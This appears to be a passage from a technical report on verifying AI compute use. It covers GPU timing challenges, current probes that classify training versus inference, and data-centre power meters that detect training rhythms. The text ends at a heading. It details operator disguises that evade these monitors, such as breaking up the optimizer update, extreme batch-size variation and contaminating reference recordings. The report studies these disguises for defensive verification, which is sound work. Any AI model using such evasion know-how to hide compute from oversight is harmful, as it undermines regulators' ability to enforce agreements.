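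Timing can give a firm limit on distance because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each message has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If NVIDIA's server receives a reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the reply must have come from within 500 kilometres. One that takes 50 milliseconds could have come from 5,000 kilometres away, or from nearby over a slow connection. The chip itself must sign the reply, or another computer near the server could answer in its place.

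The neocloud rule is NVIDIA's own condition for its customers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed to legally require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. A law would make a refusal easier to punish, but a location check would still not show who was using a chip or whether it was training a model.

*Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, in The Business Times, reports that the Trump administration moved earlier in November to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through the cloud. A chip in an approved building can pass every identity and location check while a prohibited customer trains on it from another country. NVIDIA says it will apply the new remote-access rules worldwide, but Fleet Intelligence, as described so far, would not provide the evidence needed to enforce them.

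### Testing a GPU without believing its reports

Monfared and colleagues instead assume that both the server and the GPU may report false information. They built four tests in which the verifier gives the GPU a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the task should take longer.

The first is a hash puzzle like those used in cryptocurrency mining. The GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target value. There is no known shortcut, so it tries inputs until one works. The verifier can check the answer by computing a single hash. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p attempts on average. Each attempt also needs about a megabyte of memory, which makes the work harder to offload to cheap specialised chips.

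In tests on NVIDIA's T4, an older data-centre GPU, a small language model that used 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the puzzle moderately, and one that used 9 gigabytes slowed it more. But puzzle times vary a lot by chance. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of n puzzles has a typical relative error of 1/√n. The verifier needs about 100 puzzles to measure the average to within 10%, and about 400 to measure it to within 5%.

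The second test is much steadier. The GPU squares a large number again and again, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N:

result = x^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding processors does not speed up the chain. Monfared and colleagues ran up to 256 chains side by side on the T4. In the tests alongside language models, each chain had about a million steps. This test is sensitive to work on the GPU's general-purpose circuits but less so to work on its tensor cores, which handle most of the arithmetic in modern AI.

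The third test fills that gap by making an H100 multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. One multiplication takes about 70 trillion operations. The verifier avoids repeating it by using Freivalds' algorithm. If the GPU claims that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This test only requires multiplying matrices by vectors. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing each round, so at most 1 in 32 wrong answers pass all five. The five rounds take roughly 2,200 times fewer operations than the original multiplication. Larger language models running at the same time delayed the test more, as expected.

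### The memory test

The fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The verifier first fills a large part of it with random data that cannot be compressed. At an unpredictable moment, up to two minutes after the previous check, it sends a nonce and asks for a hash that requires scattered reads from the data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over a slower link. The extra time is roughly

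delay = data fetched / speed of the link

Fetching 17.5 gigabytes at 50 gigabytes per second, for example, adds 350 milliseconds.

Monfared and colleagues made 550 measurements with a 60-gigabyte block on an H100. Response times for data held on the chip and data held outside it differed by more than 350 milliseconds, enough to tell the two apart easily. When they also ran a model with 72 billion weights, which did not fit in the remaining memory, part of the random data spilled into the server's memory and the response became visibly slower. The difference between the two conditions remained clear when the verifier was on another machine across a network.

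Monfared and colleagues propose using tiny rounding differences characteristic of each GPU model to stop an operator from sending the task to a different kind of GPU. These differences can't distinguish one H100 from another, so an operator could use a spare H100 to do the task meant for a busy one. The researchers accept this limitation in their design, but it would be a serious gap for a large cluster. Challenging every declared GPU at once would help, because each would have to hold its own block, but the operator could still use undeclared GPUs elsewhere.

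The results do not yet amount to a detector, because the researchers set no thresholds and measured no detection or false-alarm rates. They also ran the tests alongside inference, not training, so the tests show that a GPU is busy or its memory is full, but not what kind of work is responsible.

The test's limit on memory would make a large training run slower and more awkward, but would not prevent it either. With 60 gigabytes occupied, an 80-gigabyte H100 has 20 gigabytes left. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, so one GPU could hold the training data structures for a model of about 1.25 billion weights. But large runs divide a model between GPUs. Ten thousand H100s with 20 gigabytes free on each would have 200 terabytes, enough in principle for 12.5 trillion weights, before allowing for intermediate results.

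### The price of borrowing the GPU

The first three tests are intrusive when they run continuously, because they detect a model by competing with it for the chip's time. In ten-minute trials with language models running, Monfared and colleagues found that continuous puzzles noticeably reduced output speed and increased power use. The matrix test also needs about 8.6 gigabytes of memory if the two inputs use two bytes per number and the result uses four.

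Running a puzzle only occasionally would slow the GPU less. If a one-second test once a minute halved the GPU's speed during the test, the average loss of speed would be about 0.8%. To keep the loss that low in a synchronised training run, the verifier would have to test every GPU at once, which would also make it harder for one GPU to solve another's puzzle.

The memory test had a negligible effect on speed and power, but it occupied three-quarters of the H100's memory the whole time. An operator serving large models would therefore need many more chips. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so two H100s can normally hold it with 20 gigabytes to spare for customers' requests. With only 20 gigabytes free on each chip, the operator would need eight. If the test occupied less memory, the operator would need fewer chips, but there would be more room for undeclared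 work.

These tests reveal almost nothing about the operator's data, and they avoid the main weakness of Fleet Intelligence, since a false report cannot produce a correct answer in time. They are a poor choice for a busy cluster because they take GPU time or memory away from legitimate work. They would fit better where an operator has declared its chips idle, because there is no legitimate work to slow down and any delay is suspicious. To monitor chips in normal service without trusting the GPU or taking up its capacity, a verifier needs an instrument outside the GPU, such as a probe on the power cable.

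## A current probe on one GPU's power cable

A verifier who doesn't trust any data from a GPU can measure the electricity going into it. Two experiments in 2026 did this with a probe clipped around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp built a classifier to detect training in general. Kimpson instead recorded the operator's declared workload and looked for departures from it. Both methods detected nearly all the training in their main tests, but they require different prior knowledge and fail in different ways.

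### How the coil senses current

A current surrounds its wire with a magnetic field, and the field changes whenever the current does. A Rogowski coil is a thin, flexible coil of wire with no iron core, which a technician wraps around the outside of a cable. The changing field produces a small voltage in the coil:

voltage = −μ₀ × turns per metre × area of one turn × rate of change of the current

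Here μ₀ is a physical constant, about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ in standard units. Suppose the coil has 5,000 turns per metre, each enclosing one square millimetre. If the current rises by 10 amps in ten microseconds, a rate of a million amps per second, the coil produces about 6 millivolts. A circuit adds up this voltage over time to recover the current and amplifies the result. The probe in both experiments gives 50 millivolts per amp, so the 10-amp rise appears as half a volt.

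The coil sits outside the cable's insulation and takes almost no energy from the cable. Micsig, the probe's manufacturer, says the coil is 1.6 millimetres thick and adds almost no electrical resistance to the circuit. The measurement needs no software on the server, so no kernel has to wait for a reading. Neither experiment timed the GPU with and without the probe, but the coil seems unlikely to slow the GPU noticeably.

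The coil responds only to changes in current, so a steady 40 amps and a steady 4 amps look the same. The probe's range starts at 34 cycles a second, so a training step lasting a second is too slow to appear directly. It shows up indirectly because the current also fluctuates much faster, and the size of these fluctuations differs between phases of the step. The researchers measured that size in two-millisecond slices and called the result the envelope. If the envelope rises and falls once a second, the GPU is doing something that repeats once a second.

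For the same reason, this probe cannot measure total energy, which depends on the average current. To measure energy for compute accounting, a verifier would need another kind of sensor, such as a Hall-effect clamp, which measures steady currents but doesn't follow such fast changes. Kimpson points out that the probe also misses the current the card draws through its slot in the server.

The electronics retailer Kamami lists the probe at 3,400 złoty before tax, or roughly 800 euros. At that price, probes for 100,000 GPUs would cost about 80 million euros, not counting the equipment that digitizes their signals. These are laboratory instruments, and a sensor designed for this job would presumably be cheaper.

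### Recognising training in five seconds

Gargiulo and Kulp used 17 open language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights. They recorded each model during inference and during three kinds of training: ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, low-rank adaptation, and gradient accumulation, which combines gradients from several small batches before each optimizer update. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU. Ten recordings of each combination gave

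(17 × 4 + 25) × 10 = 930 recordings

Each five-second recording contains about 50 million samples, taken at 10 MHz. Software reduces it to 30 features, of which 22 describe how the fluctuations are spread across frequencies and eight describe how the envelope changes over time. No feature depends on the absolute size of the current. A two-stage random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's then labels the recording as training, inference or non-AI work.

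The researchers tested the classifier on models they had not used to fit it, and it labelled 97% of recordings correctly. Labelling every recording as training would have been correct 55% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is close to what Rahman and Tajdari achieved with once-a-second telemetry, but it needs five seconds of data instead of thirty and does not rely on the GPU's own reports.

Each model used the same batch size for inference as for training, which made the test harder because the classifier could not simply tell large jobs from small ones. But the inference workloads only processed prompts repeatedly, without generating any text. This made the test easier, so the 97% is a poor guide to how many false alarms a busy inference server would cause.

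### The quiet moment in each training step

Training is easiest to recognise by its optimizer update. The forward and backward passes keep the GPU's arithmetic circuits busy, while the update mostly moves weights and gradients to and from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this phase, which would explain why the current becomes quieter. Almost all of the signal in every phase lies below 20,000 Hz, and the phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz.

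The researchers arranged their training runs so that every recording contained at least one complete update. Recordings of a frontier run would often lack one. If a step takes 30 seconds, as it normally did in one of Tencent's jobs, at most one in six five-second recordings can contain a whole update. A verifier who monitors continuously could use longer recordings, but someone would have to recheck the accuracy.

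### Training disguised as inference

The researchers also tried four ways of making training look like inference, which added 680 recordings. The table gives detection rates for three versions of the classifier and shows how much each disguise slowed training. The detection ranges are 95% intervals that reflect differences between the 17 models. The researchers measured the slowdown on four of the models, relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

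| Broad class of disguise | Fitted only to undisguised work | Fitted to the other three disguises as well | Fitted to all four disguises, tested on new models | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing low-rank adaptation with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |

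The middle column is the best guide to how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise. There, the classifier detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time, but detected diluted low-rank adaptation only 48–88% of the time. In that disguise, the optimizer update takes up about 50 milliseconds of the five-second recording, or 1%, so it barely affects features calculated over the whole recording.

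Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a single brief dip:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope / median of the envelope)

If the envelope is normally 10 amps and falls to 3.2 amps, the depth is 0.68, which is typical for this disguise. The rule changes the label from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold (between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the version of the classifier) and more than half of the signal in the dip lies below 10,000 cycles a second. The second condition excludes moments when the GPU is idle, because the current then consists mostly of high-frequency noise.

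This simple rule raised detection of the disguise to 98–100%. But the researchers designed it for a disguise they already knew, so this result does not show how well the rule would detect a new one. They also chose the threshold so that the rule would not relabel any of their recordings of permitted work, and the false-alarm rate rose when they tested it on recordings not used to set the threshold. They have not tested the rule against an operator who knows about it, and they say their four disguises are not a comprehensive test.

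How much a disguise slows training also depends on the model. Breaking up the optimizer update reduced training speed by 56% on the smallest of the four models and by 28% on the largest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, especially as the largest has a different design from the others, but if the trend continued, a disguise would slow a frontier model less than any model in the study. For low-rank adaptation, the slowdown is larger than the table shows, because the baseline is ordinary fine-tuning, which is normally much slower.

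### Reducing two terabytes a second

At 10 MHz and two bytes a sample, one probe produces

10,000,000 × 2 = 20 megabytes per second

For 100,000 GPUs, that comes to 2 terabytes per second, or about 173 petabytes a day. Few verifiers could afford to move or store so much data, but they don't need to. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate of their recordings in steps, down to 1/256 of the original, and refitted the classifier each time. Accuracy fell only from 96.6% at the full rate to 94.6% at the lowest. It was 92.1% at 1/128 of the original rate, so differences of a few percentage points may be partly chance.

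| What each GPU sends | Per GPU | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample at 10 MHz | 20 MB/s | 2 TB/s |
| One sample in 256 | 78 KB/s | 7.8 GB/s |
| 30 features every five seconds | 24 bytes/s | 2.4 MB/s |

Even the reduced recordings would fill about 675 terabytes a day. If a small computer beside the probe calculated the features and sent only those, at four bytes each, the total would fall below the 3.6 megabytes per second that once-a-second telemetry requires. The verifier would then have to trust that computer.

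Sampling slowly from the start also requires a filter that removes fast fluctuations before the digitiser measures them, because they would otherwise appear as slow ones. Kimpson sampled about 200,000 times a second without such a filter. This hardly mattered during training, but he calculates that on an idle GPU, where the real signal is small, the misplaced fluctuations could be up to 13 times as strong as that signal.

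### Checking for the declared work

This kind of classifier depends on examples of prohibited work. Scher and Thiergart suggested a different approach in 2024. Inspectors would get temporary access to an operator's code, confirm that the cluster was running its usual permitted workloads, and record readings such as power and network activity. They would need access again only if later readings stopped matching the recorded ones or the operator introduced a new workload.

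This should be harder to fool, because hidden training would have to look like the particular work the operator declared, not just unlike ordinary training. Kimpson tested the idea on an H200 with the same kind of probe, and found no earlier experiment that had tried it with off-chip signals. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on several days, using a language model with 168 million weights. The declared workloads were processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

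He fitted an isolation forest only to recordings of these three workloads. The method repeatedly divides the recordings at random until each one is isolated. A recording that differs from the rest takes fewer divisions to isolate, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson then scored a separate set of recordings of declared work and set the alarm threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceeded. The two sets together make up the reference.

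With a complete reference, the check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second training windows under each of five kinds of disguise, though it was built without any examples of training. In a more realistic test, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. Recordings ended during four of them, and the check detected all the other 188. Of these, 47 began while an alarm was already active. For those that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. The monitor could respond this quickly because a new window started every second and three flagged windows out of five triggered an alarm.

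In all 188 episodes, the GPU alternated between training and inference. Kimpson also ran both at the same time as separate programs, and this disguise was the most similar to declared work. The check flagged every window of these runs, but the runs were part of his development data, and he did not test them as episodes in continuous monitoring.

The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the GPU was idle. More than 8.3 of those hours were idle time. The recording included only 28 minutes of text generation and no prompt processing. Having no false alarms in those 28 minutes is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, which would be far too many for a large cluster. A verifier would need much longer recordings of real inference to measure the false alarm rate.

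### Missing and contaminated references

The reference is the weak point of this approach, because the inspectors record it on chips the operator controls. Kimpson damaged his own reference in several ways to test the effect.

| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm, while idle | None |
| Contains only text generation | Every window of simultaneous training flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Visible |
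| Idle time added when setting the threshold, but not in the fit | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Training makes up 5% of the recordings that set the threshold | Hardest disguise missed completely | Fewer flags than before | Silent |
| Training makes up 7% of the recordings in the fit | Ordinary full fine-tuning missed completely | No extra flags | Silent |

The monitor classifies any workload that inspectors forgot to record as foreign, so the omission is easy to notice. If they forget to record an idle GPU, the alarm goes off whenever the GPU is idle. The monitor is useless until someone corrects the mistake.

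Contamination has the opposite effect and makes the monitor accept too much. Kimpson based his threshold on 340 windows of declared work, then added 18 windows of training (90 seconds of recording) to that set. The training windows made up 5% of the enlarged set and had its highest scores. He placed the threshold at the score that only the top 5% exceeded, so it rose to the level of the training windows. Hidden training with slightly lower scores then passed as normal. Declared work also scored below the new threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms and appeared to be working correctly.

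Training windows in the data used to fit the isolation forest have a similar effect, because the forest then classifies training as declared work. Just 50 of these windows, about four minutes of training, made the check miss full fine-tuning in a later run. But the check still caught all of the low-rank adaptation, and it missed all of the simultaneous training and inference only when training made up about 60% of the fitting data.

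An honest mistake can also cause a silent failure. In the row where idle time affects only the threshold, somebody left a workload out of one set of recordings but included it in the other, with no training or cheating involved. A verifier should therefore check that both sets include every declared workload.

### Testing the monitor with known training

If the monitor raises no alarm, the operator may be honest or the monitor may be broken. The verifier can test the monitor by running a known training job, which immediately exposes some failures. When idle time had raised the threshold, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of windows of openly run training, while a working monitor flagged all of them.

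The contaminated threshold passes the same test. With those 18 windows of training in the reference, Kimpson found that the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of openly run training but none of the training under the hardest disguise. Passing shows that the monitor can detect work at least as unusual as the test job, but hidden training may look much more like the declared work. A useful test job therefore has to be about as hard to distinguish from the declared work as the training the verifier fears. Someone still has to imagine how an operator might hide training, which is part of the problem this approach was meant to avoid.

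When recording the reference, inspectors can do more to protect it by insisting on watching the recordings and repeating them over several days. In one of Kimpson's smaller tests, a reference made from four minutes of a single run flagged 29% of text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run.

Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may not be able to tell whether they are seeing the code that really runs. They also say that access to the code could expose secrets, so they suggest neutral inspectors, or inspectors who live at the site and have little contact with their home country.

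Another option, proposed by Baker and colleagues, is to record the declared workloads on similar chips that the verifier has secured. This would stop the operator from hiding training in the recordings, but the method would work only if the recorded patterns also held on the operator's own chips, and the verifier's chips could contain a hidden backdoor. Kimpson likens the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors can compare a warhead with a reference object but must first establish that the reference is genuine.

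### What the verifier must know beforehand

| | Classifying prohibited work | Checking declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Labelled examples of training, permitted work and likely disguises | Trustworthy recordings of every declared workload |
| Where to record them | The verifier's own GPUs | The operator's GPUs, or very similar ones |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work looks like training | The work does not look like anything declared |
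| Main weakness | Unfamiliar disguises and unfamiliar permitted work | An incomplete or contaminated reference |

To test how well a classifier transfers between experiments, Kimpson also fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to his own. The one fitted only to undisguised work missed his hardest disguise completely. The one also fitted to disguised training detected it, but labelled every window of declared prompt processing as training. A verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which mistake to expect.

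Kimpson did not repeat the original work exactly. He used fewer features, a lower sampling rate and a model more than 20 times smaller than any in the original. His classifier reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97%. When he fitted a classifier to recordings from the GPU he was monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes too, with three false alarms in the 28 minutes of text generation. The results suggest that the choice of recordings matters at least as much as the choice of method.

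Kimpson's check stayed in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared scientific-style calculations, while the classifier correctly labelled them as not training. The check also flagged a run that performed the training computations but discarded every update. It therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare all work, where any undeclared work is a reason to ask questions. Under a rule that restricts only training, many of its alarms would be irrelevant.

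Even a perfect match does not show how much of the declared work took place. Baker and colleagues worry that an operator might run a workload in fewer chip-hours while keeping its physical pattern, and use the time saved for something else. They call for research on whether this is possible. Until that is known, a verifier would still need an independent check on the amount of work, such as re-running samples of it.

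Keeping the reference recordings complete could become the main burden. Kimpson used one model and three workloads. A company serving 20 models on two types of GPU would need at least 40 sets of recordings, and a software change might make some of them outdated. Inference under varying customer demand might also produce patterns so diverse that hidden training would fit among them. Kimpson did not test this, but even with one small model, a few windows of declared text generation scored higher than the lowest-scoring window of hidden training.

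### Access to the cable and to the secrets in it

Both experiments used one H200 NVL, a plug-in card with a power cable that a technician can reach. Many large clusters instead use GPUs mounted on shared boards. According to Baker and colleagues, measuring each of these chips precisely may require manufacturers to redesign the server so that a sensor fits between the chip and its power supply. Clipping one probe around a cable that feeds several GPUs would be simpler, but neither experiment tested this. The experiments also didn't cover a training run spread over many GPUs, where each GPU regularly waits for the others. Those pauses might make training easier to recognise, and the probe would still detect them if equipment such as *EasyRider* smoothed the power further upstream.

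A verifier might hope to save money by monitoring only a sample of GPUs. If a hidden run used 10,000 of a site's 100,000 GPUs, 44 probes on randomly chosen GPUs would have a 99% chance of including at least one that was taking part:

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99

But the operator could see where the probes were and train on the other GPUs. The verifier would have to move them unpredictably, or put an identical sealed case on every GPU and keep secret which cases contained a working probe.

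Anyone relying on probes must also make sure that all the power passes through them. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident packaging, cameras, and inspections for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors could read the devices on site under the owner's supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do, and the owner could open a random sample of devices to check for unauthorised functions. Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably need a continuous presence at the site, which is a considerable demand even though the probes have almost no effect on the computation.

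The recordings may reveal more than the type of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites earlier research in which observers worked out a model's architecture from the magnetic field around a GPU. Recordings could also expose text. Some language models send each token to a few of many specialised parts, called experts, and the choice of experts gives clues to the token. *Gabriel Kulp*, a page about Kulp's work at the research training programme MATS, gives the example of using power fluctuations to see which experts a model used, and then guessing the text. This is a line of research that neither current-probe experiment attempted, but an operator with confidential customers would want to know whether it works before accepting a probe.

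Reducing the sampling rate by a factor of 256 may not remove this risk, since it still leaves one sample every 26 microseconds. If a model with 40 layers takes 20 milliseconds to generate a token, each layer runs for 500 microseconds, long enough for about 19 samples. Sending only 30 features every five seconds would hide far more, because each set would cover 250 tokens. The operator would then want assurance that the device beside the cable discards the rest of the data.

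## A power meter for a whole data centre

A verifier could replace thousands of GPU probes with one meter on the supply to the whole site. The meter would reveal much less about what each chip computes, and at 20 four-byte readings a second it would produce only about 7 megabytes of data a day. But its reading combines the power used by every accelerator with that of the cooling, network and storage equipment, so the verifier has to detect a training run from the total. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a method for doing this. In tests on simulated five-minute power recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training at a 1% false-alarm rate.

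### Why a training site pulses

The pulse is large because the accelerators all pause together to exchange gradients. If 10,000 GPUs each cut their power by 200 watts during the pause, the site's power falls by 2 megawatts. If they paused at unrelated moments, most of the rises and falls would cancel, and the total would fluctuate by roughly √10,000 = 100 times one GPU's swing, or 20 kilowatts.

Kimpson and colleagues took their model of this pulse from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, by Min-Seung Ko and Hao Zhu. A run takes between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, depending on the model and the hardware. The accelerators draw high power for 55–80% of each step, then about 30% less while they communicate. The result is close to a square wave. If the high-power phase takes up 65% of the step, the part of the wave that repeats once per step has an amplitude of

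(2/π) × 0.3 × sin(0.65π) ≈ 17%

of the run's peak power.

Individual steps also vary in length by about 10%, but this only blurs the rhythm because long and short steps average out. Lasting slowdowns, such as those from overheating chips or congested links, shift its frequency. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added drift to the model, so that the frequency can move away from its usual value and gradually return. With a drift of 0.1 Hz, a run averaging one step a second typically varies between about 0.9 and 1.1 steps a second.

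Inference has no such shared rhythm, because the batch of requests keeps changing and separate copies of a model don't wait for each other. In the simulations, its power draw fluctuates at all frequencies from 0.1 to 4 Hz, with no lasting peak. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made the simulated inference noisy. It fluctuates more than training in the frequency range their detector searches, but its strongest frequency stands out about ten times less.

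Each simulated site has one main job that accounts for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, plus four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs that share the remaining 10%. The main job is inference at an honest site and training at a dishonest one. The small runs also produce weak rhythms, so the detector can't raise an alarm at every rhythm it finds.

### Following a rhythm that moves

The detector adapts a method for following a changing tone, which engineers developed for passive sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It has four steps:

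1. Subtract the average power and cut the five-minute trace into 16-second frames. A new frame starts every 8 seconds, which gives 36 frames.
2. Calculate each frame's spectrum, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 = 0.0625 Hz apart, so there are 23 of them between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide each of the 23 values by their median in that frame and take the natural logarithm. A frequency of typical strength scores 0, and one 7.4 times as strong scores 2. This stops a general rise in power from looking like a rhythm.
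4. Choose one frequency in every frame so that the resulting path is as strong as possible without jumping about.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, and L(kⱼ, j) is its strength from the third step. The second sum adds up how many positions the path moves from frame to frame. The penalty for each position moved is λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. "Max" means the software uses the path with the highest total.

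Suppose the strongest frequencies in three frames score 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2, and the path has to move one position to follow them. Then V = (6.0 − 1) / 3 ≈ 1.67. In the full simulations, the alarm threshold was about 0.91. One pure-inference example scored 0.73 because its strong frequencies kept changing, and the penalties for following them cancelled most of the gain.

There are 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. For each frequency in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, since a worse path to the same point can never become the better one. Each new frame then needs 23 × 23 comparisons, or about 18,500 for the whole trace.

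Kimpson and colleagues compared the tracker with two tests for a fixed frequency. The matched filter finds the tallest peak in the spectrum of the whole trace. The F-test checks for a wave that stays in phase for the full five minutes.

| Drift | Viterbi tracker | Matched filter | F-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | At most 3% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% | At most 3% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% | At most 3% |

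With still more drift, the tracker detected 99% of runs at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A theoretical benchmark given the average spectra of both kinds of simulated site detected every run, so the tracker misses very little of the signal in the recordings.

These rates come from 200 simulated traces of each kind, using a threshold that flagged two of the honest ones. With so few traces, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%, or roughly one to ten false alarms a day for a verifier who checks every five minutes.

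### How fast the meter must be

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. Most routine records are far coarser than that. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that training looks like a large and fairly steady industrial load on an hourly scale.

Slow sampling makes the rhythm appear at a false frequency, as it does with once-a-second GPU readings. If a run takes 0.9 steps a second and the meter is read once a second, the rhythm appears at 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 Hz, outside the search range. At one reading a second, the tracker's detection rate fell to 33%.

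At two readings a second, a 1.2 Hz rhythm appears at a false frequency of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 Hz, but this is inside the search range and the tracker still finds it. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling would remove this rhythm, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

Averaging is a separate problem, because each reading may combine a high-power phase with a low-power one. If the meter averages over τ seconds, a rhythm of frequency f keeps this share of its amplitude:

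|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

| Averaging time | Amplitude left at 0.9 Hz |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 70% |
| 1 second | 11% |
| 7 seconds | 4% |

A rhythm of exactly 1 Hz disappears in a one-second average because every reading covers one whole step. Even with 20 readings a second, one-second averaging cut the tracker's detection rate to 32%, while half-second averaging left it at 94%.

The last row of the table matters because Ardestani and colleagues describe a power management system at Meta that averages its readings over seven seconds, to avoid reacting to brief spikes that its circuit breakers can tolerate. A verifier could not simply ask for these averages. However, suitable instruments are already common on the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) mentions units that report 30 or 60 times a second.

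The electrical equipment between the accelerators and the meter can also weaken the rhythm. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that removed at least 90% of the fluctuation around 1.0–1.2 Hz, the detection rate fell to 45–63%. A verifier would need to test for this effect at each site, for instance by running a known load and checking how much of its rhythm reaches the meter.

### What it costs to hide

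An operator who knows how the detector works can try to make the rhythm irregular. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. Random delays hid at most 24% of windows, and at that setting training took 159% longer.

Extreme variation in the amount of work per step was the only disguise that worked well. One version hid 55% of windows and another 73%. Neither left the GPUs idle, so neither reduced the number of examples processed per second. But a step that combines a very large number of examples makes less progress per example, so the operator has to process more of them to get an equally good model.

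To measure how much computation the disguise adds, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computation to reach the same loss (the model's error on its training task), while the version that hid 73% needed 93% more. A sensible operator would therefore choose the second version, which would extend a 90-day run to about 174 days on the same chips.

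The overhead could be lower for a frontier model. Adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the 93% to 81%, after trying only a few settings. For the other version, a standard formula for the effect of batch size predicts an overhead between 53% and 184%, depending on how large a batch the model can learn from efficiently. The formula is only a rough guide, since it predicted 163% for the small model, where the measured overhead was 267%.

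The Viterbi score uses only the best path. A related method that adds up the evidence from all paths raised the detection rate for disguised training from 45% to 61% for one version of the disguise and from 28% to 36% for the other.

An operator could also hide a training run behind a large amount of genuine inference, and the simulations provide less evidence about this than they seem to. In the test where training took up a smaller share of the site's power, the tracker detected every run, but the rest of the power went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms. In another test, unrelated work took half the load, and every classifier detected the training. A training run that uses 10% or 20% of the power at a busy inference site remains untested.

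The simulated inference fluctuates by 40% of its peak power, a figure meant for a single copy of a model. With 100 independent copies, much of the fluctuation would cancel out and the total would vary by only about 4%, making a weak training rhythm easier for the verifier to find.

### Why a day of readings may not be enough

A frontier run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the verifier has many chances to catch it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated whole days, each with 288 windows, and combined the results. For each window they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 honest windows that scored at least as high. They then turned p into a multiplier:

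e = 1 / (2√p)

A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, and one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The alarm goes off once the running product passes 1,000. The chance that an honest site ever triggers it should be below 0.1%. In the simulations, three of 2,000 honest sites triggered it in a day.

| Time watched | Caught under the 267% disguise | Caught under the 93% disguise |
|---|---|---|
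| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

The windows of one run are not independent, because the run's usual step rate stays the same and the disguise works much better at some rates than at others. A 27% chance of detection per window therefore does not guarantee that every run is caught within a day, as it would if the windows were independent. Under the lower-overhead disguise, the tracker flagged only 1–7% of windows for runs that took between about 0.9 and 1.3 steps a second. For 15 of the 200 runs, it flagged 2% or less.

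A site where the tracker flags 2% of windows is hard to distinguish from an honest one, where it flags 1% by mistake. The first produces about six flags a day and the second about three. If false alarms are independent, an honest site will still have six or more on about 7% of days, so a verifier who treated six flags as proof would accuse many innocent operators. For 25 of the 26 runs that went undetected all day, the evidence was not growing on average, so watching for a month would not have helped, at least with this test.

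Choosing when to start the test is also harder in practice than in the simulations, where every run was already training when the test began. At an honest site, each window shrinks the running product by about 18% on average, so after one day it would be around 10⁻²⁴. A run that started the next morning would have to raise the product from there to the alarm threshold before it was detected, so the verifier would have to restart the test regularly. With a new test every day, 1,000 honest sites would produce about one false accusation a day at the intended error rate.

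### What real sites show

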